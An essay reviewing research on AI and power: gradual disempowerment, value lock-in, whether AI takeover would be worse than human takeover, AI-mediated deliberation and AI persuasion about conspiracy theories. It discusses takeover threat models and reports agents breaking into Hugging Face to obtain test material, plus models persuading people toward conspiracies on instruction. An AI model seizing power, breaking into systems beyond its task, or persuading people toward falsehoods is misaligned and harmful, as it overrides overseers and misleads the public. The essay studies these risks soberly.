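Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil. A government that gets its money from oil doesn't need to tax its citizens, so it can more easily ignore them. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) found that oil-rich states tended to be less democratic. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still is. But an oil state still needs some of its people to work and fight, and a fully automated state might not.

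They also argue that AI could change culture. Until now, a society whose beliefs made people stop working or having children became poorer or died out. If AI did the work, a society with such beliefs could still get richer. Companies could also use AI to produce most of what people read and watch, selecting whatever kept their attention.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts the point about culture but doubts that people in general would lose control. If AI did all the work and earned no wages, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI did earn wages, governments could tax them. People with money would still decide which films and AI companions succeeded. Davidson also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies could lose power if each of them had an honest, superintelligent adviser to warn them. He thinks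 extreme concentration of power is about ten times as likely as everybody losing power despite aligned AI.

For most people, that wouldn't be much consolation. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of shares, and the poorer half own about 1%. If wages disappeared and nothing else changed, humanity as a whole could become much richer while billions of people had no income.

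A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar objection, asking why a politician wouldn't win an election by promising to stop the economy from building gold statues of AI gods while people starved. Earlier in the exchange, one of the paper's authors predicted that trouble would begin with AI rights. If AI could own property, shareholders could no longer assume that profits were theirs.

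Davidson also tries to construct a more plausible version of the story. He imagines about 20 frontier developers in several blocs, all selling slightly misaligned AI that gives its users an advantage over other people. Users gradually adopt beliefs that excuse this, such as that the distant future doesn't matter or that an AI is entitled to spend resources on whatever it likes. They also choose AI that tells them not to worry. Careful people refuse to take part, and so own less and less of the economy. In this version nobody has to be disempowered by force, and honest advice is still available, but most people don't want it.

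Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any that improves them, as if society would slide towards catastrophe without resisting. Historically, people have resisted technologies that threatened them. In 2026, American voters were already rejecting data centers, though most voters still had their jobs. Jedlička therefore expects serious social conflict before AI becomes powerful enough to take over, because people can see the threat coming.

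That makes a quiet decline less likely, but people have to resist while they can still win. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organization that has the legal right to switch off an AI and can physically reach the switch, but has nothing else to run its hospitals or banks. The organization could prepare by keeping a backup system, training staff to work without the AI and practising the changeover. This costs money every year, and a competitor that skips these preparations will look more efficient until something goes wrong.

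### How long bad rule could last

Dictatorships have always ended. Dictators die, their heirs quarrel, and other countries overtake theirs. If a regime has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI cut that annual risk to 0.01%, the regime would have a 99% chance of lasting a century and would probably last for thousands of years.

Lock-in is a state in which particular values or rulers become very hard to change for a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-In* argues that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can, would make extreme lock-in technically feasible. A human institution drifts because new people join it and interpret its aims differently. An institution run by AI could store a detailed record of its founders' aims, copy itself exactly and check each copy for changes. It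 might also be much better at noticing rebellion.

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill gives other ways in which decisions made this century might last, including settling space, creating beings that don't die, and people altering their own minds. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking over. That would reduce the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, by only about 18%, so most of the uncertainty would remain.

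Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* criticizes MacAskill's earlier work on lock-in. It says MacAskill wanted civilization to create a central power that could halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power could itself lock in bad values. Hanson also pointed out that aliens would provide competition in about a billion years, but that would be too late to help anyone living under a dictator before then.

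### Would free and rich people choose well?

In "Better Futures", a series of essays that Forethought published in August 2025, MacAskill doubts that people with enormous wealth and plenty of time would work out how to live, even if societies avoid dictatorship. He co-wrote two of the essays with Fin Moorhouse.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) defines a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half the value of the best future humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are happy and free, war has ended, and nature flourishes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even this future might fall well short of half.

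One reason is that a future can go badly wrong in one respect while going well in every other. They compare its value to a product of many factors. With ten factors, a future that scored 90% on each would have a total value of only about 35%, and one that scored 100% on nine and 10% on the last would have a total value of 10%. A society might treat its human citizens wonderfully while owning trillions of conscious digital workers whose interests it ignored. It might fill the galaxy with blissful minds that never do anything, which is ideal if only pleasure matters but close to worthless if friendship and achievement matter too. Past societies made errors this serious about slavery and the treatment of women, often without realizing it.

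Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average have 5–10% of its possible value. Suppose the figure is 10% and the chance of survival is 80%. Guaranteeing survival would then gain 2% of the possible value (an extra 20% chance of a future worth 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% of the missing 90%), or 36 times as much. But this comparison assumes complete success and leaves out how hard each goal is to achieve, and people know much more about preventing extinction than about perfecting the universe.

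The estimate also depends on an unusual way of measuring value. In these essays, a guaranteed common-sense utopia is worth less than half of the best future only if accepting a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better. Most people would surely refuse that gamble, even at 60–40. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious in these terms. They reply that intuition deals badly with very large numbers, and that most of the precise moral theories they work through turn out to be demanding. Someone who trusts the intuition to refuse more than the theories can reasonably conclude that the target is bigger than MacAskill and Moorhouse think.

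### Can reflection find the target?

Some readers of early drafts told MacAskill and Moorhouse that even a global dictator might do well, because a dictator with superintelligent advisers would eventually discover what was good and want to bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that the dictator would do either.

People seem to agree about a lot today, but mostly about things like health and money, which are useful for almost any purpose. They have also done very little moral reflection, and small differences in how they think could grow into large disagreements as they reflect more. Better advice won't necessarily resolve those disagreements, because people can choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do now.

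The philosopher Derek Parfit was more hopeful. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival moral traditions agree, and compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. If he was right, further moral thinking should bring people closer to agreement. He had pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that philosophers had been studying non-religious ethics seriously for only a short time, so we can infer little from their present disagreement about where they will end up. Michael Huemer, in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), took the spread of liberal values over several centuries as evidence that people were discovering moral truths.

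MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that liberal values might have spread because of who won wars or because they suited industrial economies. Progress so far has also relied on victims who could speak up. Chickens can't do that, and engineers could design digital workers never to complain.

But their strongest point is about motivation. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange or demanding that people learn them without changing their behavior, just as many people agree they should give more to charity and don't. If there are no such truths, it is hard to see why everyone's reflections should lead to the same conclusions. In either case, a dictator might prefer not to learn where moral reflection would lead.

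Abundance may make powerful people more generous, because those who can already buy everything they want have less reason to spend the next billion on themselves. But today's billionaires give away only around 6% of what they could without getting poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn some $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy.

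### Bargaining instead of agreeing

People may not need to agree if they can trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a small group wants to create as many happy beings as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the small group all the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such trades are the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future. The possibility of trade is the main reason MacAskill raised his estimate from below 1%.

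It works much less well when both sides want as much of everything as possible for incompatible purposes. Threats could also ruin it. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture huge numbers of them unless people who do care handed over their resources. If even a few such threats were carried out, the suffering could outweigh much of the good.

Bargaining also requires power to be shared among enough people that, for each thing that matters, at least one of them cares about it. If only three people controlled the future and none of them cared about digital minds, nobody would bargain on behalf of those minds. So even someone confident that the three are decent has a reason to want power spread more widely.

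The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin would have rejected the idea of a single best future. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he argued that some great goods conflict, so no society can have them all, and that people who believe in a final solution tend to think it justifies any sacrifice. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for some of this by favouring bargains between different moral views. But Berlin would probably still have objected to giving a future a score out of 100, and his warning applies especially to anyone who controls a superintelligence and thinks they know which future is best.

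### Would AI be a better ruler?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI taking over the world would be less bad than a person doing so. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it. Developers can watch a model much more closely and choose to reward only good behaviour. A human dictator might also hurt people for pleasure or revenge, which an AI with strange goals would have little reason to do.

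The comparison has to be between a person who would seize power and an AI that would do the same. This makes the AI look worse, because its developers would have tried to prevent it from seizing power and failed. What people want is roughly known, but an AI whose training had gone wrong could want almost anything. Davidson replies that the failure might be limited, because training might have made the AI kind even though it failed to make it accept human correction.

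He wrote this in January 2025, when he described AI models as "really nice and ethical". He also warned that companies would increasingly train them on automated tasks, which reward getting the job done more than being kind. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 in search of material for a test fit that warning much better than his description of the models at the time. They weren't cruel, but an AI can be a terrible ruler without cruelty if it pursues its task without caring who is in the way.

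A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, however, recalls that earlier discussions concluded that human takeover was probably better on average than AI takeover.

Another reply is that people can correct human rulers. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that political theorists should worry less about who ought to rule and more about how to stop bad rulers from doing too much damage. Human rulers grow old, need help and can lose elections. This is a strong argument for keeping power with many people who can remove one another, but a much weaker one for preferring a human dictator to an AI, since a dictator with loyal robots, and perhaps medicine that prevents ageing, would be almost as hard to remove as an AI.

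People could also choose to hand some decisions to AI, which is very different from an AI seizing them. Davidson thinks not doing so could be a grave mistake once there is strong evidence that an AI is aligned, and compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers some support, arguing that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Similarly, a patient under anaesthetic has no control over the surgeon but has chosen the operation. However, the patient can find another surgeon after waking up, so the comparison holds only as long as people can take the decisions back.

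Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the debate is premature. *Aligned to whom?*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody can yet give a superintelligence any particular goals, so it doesn't matter whose goals people would choose. They call superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp" and want an international ban on building it. They also think that asking who should control it is dangerous, because the question makes superintelligence sound like a prize and encourages countries to race for it.

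If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the technology, they are right that a ban should come first. People who fear dictatorship and people who fear extinction could support the same ban without agreeing about anything else. But once someone learned how to aim a superintelligence, the question of who should control it would return. Yudkowsky and Soares tentatively suggest having it pursue what all living people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish they were, wherever those wishes agree. They favour including everybody mainly because people who disagree would find that easiest to accept. Whoever was about to build the superintelligence would also have to accept it, and give up the chance to put their own wishes first.

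## Can AI and new institutions help divided societies decide better?

Societies could use ordinary AI to find out what their members already agree on, long before anyone could ask a superintelligence to work out what all living people would want. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could make careful public discussion affordable on a large scale, and so reduce the distrust and hostility that the pessimist points to. Even if they are right about the tools, governments might not adopt them before transformative AI arrives.

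The political scientist James Fishkin describes the underlying difficulty as a trilemma. A good democratic process would include everyone, give them an equal say and have them think carefully, but it is hard to do all three. Elections include everyone and give them an equal say, but don't ensure that they think carefully. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study an issue and make recommendations, give members an equal say and have them think carefully, but typically have only 50 to 200 members.

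### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

1. About five people each spend five minutes privately writing down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and their reasons.
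2. A language model uses these opinions to draft a number of possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes, and shows the group the drafts that do best.
4. The people rank these drafts themselves, and each privately writes a criticism of the winner.
5. The machine uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the group ranks those. Finally, each person chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

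The simulated election in the third step contributes most to the quality of the statements, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a follow-up paper on the machine. Suppose the machine drafts three statements for a group of five people: one in favour of lowering the voting age, one against, and one in favour of lowering it only for local elections. It predicts that two people would rank the statement in favour first, the local version second and the statement against last. It predicts that another two would rank them in the reverse order, and that the fifth would put the local version first.

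The local version is only one person's favourite, so it would lose a count of first choices. But three of the five prefer it to the statement in favour, and three prefer it to the statement against, so a voting method that compares the drafts in pairs will choose it. Such a method can find a compromise that hardly anyone would have proposed but most people can accept.

### What the trial found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with people by making one member of each group a mediator and offering them a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest advantage over mediators who weren't professionals.

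The groups also became less divided, which is more impressive. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the share of a group on one side from the share on the other, so a group split 80% to 20% scored 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. When participants only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement didn't change.

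However, groups also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The procedure probably matters more than who writes the statements. The machine's main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while a person takes several minutes and would struggle to read a thousand opinions.

The AI mediator included minority opinions in its statements instead of ignoring them to please the majority. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions about 29% of the weight. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%. People still moved towards the majority's view somewhat more often than towards the minority's.

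Tessler and colleagues then recruited a representative sample of 200 British people for three weekly online sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but opinions about Brexit didn't change. The Brexit result is discouraging for using the machine on disputes that have become part of people's political identity. AI policy may be easier, since most people haven't yet taken sides.

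### Is agreement the right aim?

Some critics think the machine is designed for the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely with each other. Volpe points out that Habermas himself didn't say discussion should be organized to produce agreement. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Participants in the trial never spoke to each other, so they had little chance to form relationships.

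The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that people trust the machine because it seems objective, according to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*. The machine's designers chose how to train it and how to combine the rankings, and different choices could produce different statements. When Tessler and colleagues checked, they found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements explained the changes of opinion in their British sample. But a frontier developer built the machine, so its statements about regulating such developers would need independent checking.

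The machine also doesn't check facts. If five people share a mistaken belief about how AI companies test their models, it may write them a well-worded statement that repeats the mistake. Conventional assemblies hear from experts for this reason.

Later experiments have mostly tested other kinds of AI assistance. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that a bot could get small groups to consider more arguments about AI in healthcare, even when participants knew it was a bot. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) tested an AI facilitator on 894 adults, whose opinions on contested proposals moved by only 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The facilitator followed rules that people could read, and cited the ones behind each decision. That would make it easier to notice if someone had set it up to steer the group.

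None of these tools removes the limit on people's time. As *Habermolt* (2026) points out, a machine can summarize thousands of opinions, but the participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Some people also dislike the idea of AI running a discussion. Germans who learned that it would were less willing to join than those who expected human facilitators.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

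People who disagree about basic facts will have trouble reaching a sensible compromise, as they did over vaccines. AI might help here too. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that specific evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked to it about something unrelated.

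The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that people hold such beliefs to meet emotional needs, which would make evidence largely useless for changing them.

In 2026 *Science* warned readers about problems with the data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers hadn't screened participants quite as they had described, and that a coding error had put extra rows in the public dataset. In September the researchers released corrected data on 2,044 people, which still showed a reduction of about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. The finding seems sound,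 although the original paper was carelessly prepared.

Newer experiments suggest why these conversations work. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the AI was about as persuasive when it disclosed that it was trying to persuade people, when its answers were half as long, and when it sent one tailored message instead of having a conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments. Conversations also work on political beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tested them on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud, and the strongest believers changed their minds the most.

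Rumours are harder to debunk when hardly anyone knows the facts. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 murder of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about each event by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat. In the Trump case, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on advising people to wait for it.

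A seven-point drop would take someone from 70% sure to 63% sure, which is useful, but they would still be a believer. The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked to the debunking AI were less suspicious about a second attempt on Trump's life. But the Kirk conversations had no clear effect on what people believed about a mass shooting at a church a few weeks later.

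All these participants had also agreed to be in a study. Someone who thinks AI companies are part of the conspiracy is unlikely to spend time with a chatbot that tries to correct them.

### Do people need each other?

Deliberative polls measure how citizens' views change when they meet to discuss an issue. Organizers survey a random, representative sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, put them in small groups to talk, and let them question experts who disagree with each other. Then the organizers survey the participants again.

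*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls conducted between 2019 and 2023. One poll, a forum connected with Meta, covered AI chatbots, including how human a chatbot should seem. In the study, 4,088 other Americans discussed one group of proposals with one of six AI models or, in the control group, chatted about travel.

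On average, the AI conversations tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had. This is fairly reassuring, since the models weren't trying to persuade anyone and people seem to have responded to relevant information. But the AI conversations didn't narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which the polls had narrowed by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear. Another possible reason is that a chatbot isn't a member of the other party. The most successful treatments for partisan hostility introduced people to someone likeable from the other party, and a chatbot can't easily take that person's place. AI that brings people together therefore looks more promising than AI that talks to each person alone.

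### What governments do with the answers

Citizens' assemblies can't improve decisions if governments ignore them. Their members may also differ from the wider public. Organizers usually invite people at random, then choose among those who accept so that the members match the population in traits such as age, sex and region. But they can't match every trait. People willing to give up several weekends to discuss AI are probably more interested in it than their neighbours, and perhaps more patient.

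In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, asked 60 randomly selected residents to discuss AI over three weekends. Their recommendations were not binding. They also came too late to influence the most important law on the subject, the EU's AI Act, because European negotiators had settled its main terms the previous December.

Taiwan did much better with a narrower problem. Criminals were using AI to make fake advertisements in which celebrities appeared to recommend investments. In March 2024 the digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers, who discussed the problem online in groups of ten with help from AI. The volunteers wanted platforms to take responsibility for the advertisements they carried. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law requiring large platforms to verify their advertisers.

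Hardly anyone defends fraud, and the ministry that organized the discussion already wanted to act. Rules that cost AI companies more and divide politicians would be a harder test. Earlier citizens' assemblies on other divisive subjects had mixed results. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion in 2017. Voters approved the change in a referendum the next year, and legal abortion services began in January 2019. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 people "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. The members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had followed their proposals.

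The Irish assembly led to a vote that politicians had to respect, while the French one depended on a president's promise. An assembly on AI should therefore start with a commitment that parliament or the public will vote on its proposals, because a government could otherwise ignore them.

### AI is also good at misleading people

Talking people out of a false belief takes much the same ability as talking them into one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model then argued for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

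| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o was about equally good at promoting and debunking conspiracy theories, and its ordinary safeguards made little difference. In the first two experiments, people thought the AI that promoted the theories had better arguments than the one that debunked them. Telling the model to be truthful removed most of its ability to mislead people while hardly affecting its ability to correct them. It could still mislead people a little by selecting true facts and leaving out context.

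When told to promote the theories, GPT-5.2, which isn't in the table, mostly refused and often argued against them, lowering belief by 14 points. A company can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three companies in the test hadn't done so with the models tested.

When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Debunking a theory also made people much less willing to post in favour of it, while promoting one had little effect on what they were willing to post. But someone would have to notice a real propaganda campaign before they could correct it, and the people it had reached would have to listen to the correction.

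Political campaigns have a reason to accept less accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. They varied the models' size, training, instructions and information about each person. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference.

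The most persuasive instruction was to give people lots of facts and evidence. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Apparently, a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones. People can't check dozens of claims during a conversation, so a false statement that sounds like evidence may persuade them as well as a true one.

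Chatbots can mislead voters even when nobody intends it. Before the November 2026 elections, 21% of American adults had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, or planned to. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that a nonprofit group tested seven chatbots in October and found that 14% of their answers to practical questions about voting were wrong or out of date. The share was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, but the group said it got similar results on the website.

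A voter who gets the wrong deadline from a chatbot may miss the chance to vote. These errors are probably easier to fix than deliberate persuasion, because everyone agrees on the right answer and election officials publish it.

### What if each side has its own AI?

Even an accurate AI can't settle a dispute between people who don't trust it. Americans already choose news that suits their politics, and they could do the same with chatbots. AI neutrality was already a partisan issue by July 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid buying what he called "woke" AI.

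Hewitt and colleagues tested six models from American and Chinese companies and found that they had very similar effects on people's political views, so there was little sign at the time that different AIs were dividing opinion. This is encouraging, but it may just mean that the companies had trained their models on similar material. A political party that wanted its own persuasive chatbot wouldn't need a frontier developer's help. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to be about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

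If both parties did this, their efforts might partly cancel out, as television advertisements often do. But the side with more money could reach more people, and both sides would gain by choosing persuasion over accuracy. Voters could end up about as divided as before and worse informed. A mediator that both sides accepted would also be harder to find.

A shared AI mediator is most likely to work if the parties choose it together, can inspect how it works and can reject its statements. Each side could also use its own AI to check the mediator for bias. This is more realistic than expecting everyone to trust one company's model, though the sides would first have to cooperate without the mediator's help.

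### How long institutions take

In the early 2000s, people began to complain that the American system for allocating kidneys was unfair to some patients. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes the consultations that followed as successful, except that they took 20 years. The Irish process took a little over two years from the assembly's first meeting to the first legal services. Taiwan went from its online assembly to a law in about four months.

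Expected timelines for AI are much shorter than 20 years, but they vary widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil puts his median estimate for full automation at 2040.

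If a government started an assembly on AI in January 2027 and moved at Taiwan's speed, it would have a law by that summer. At Ireland's speed, the new rules would take effect in spring 2029, leaving hardly any time to spare if Patel is right. At the speed of the kidney reforms, they would arrive in 2047, too late even if Erdil is right.

AI can shorten delays only where people are waiting for work that AI can do. A tool that summarizes opinions in seconds saves little time if the delay comes from a committee that won't schedule a vote. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) describe parliaments and regulators as struggling to keep pace with technology in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. Better public discussion won't help them much if the companies they want to regulate can still persuade a governor to weaken the bill.

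But slow institutions may also slow AI's effects. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of those effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, especially at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But a hospital still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes before a better model changes how it treats patients. Kapoor and colleagues still want institutional reform, and they call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

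This argument is convincing for jobs, medicine and most government services. If employers take years to reorganize, legislators have years to respond, and they can learn from the places that change first. The argument is much less convincing for harm that doesn't depend on society adopting anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to wait for an organization to change its procedures. Frontier developers use their own models almost immediately, and a small group planning a coup or a cyberattack could adopt AI faster than a hospital could.

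Governments could therefore use slower and more thorough processes for questions such as how to share AI's profits or how to use AI in schools. Rules for frontier developers are more urgent and may need less deliberation, because most Americans already want the government to keep AI under human control. An assembly could still help decide what that should mean in practice, such as which test results should block a release. If pacing gained the year or two that Amodei hoped for, there would be time for one process as long as Ireland's, provided the legislature had already promised to vote on the result.
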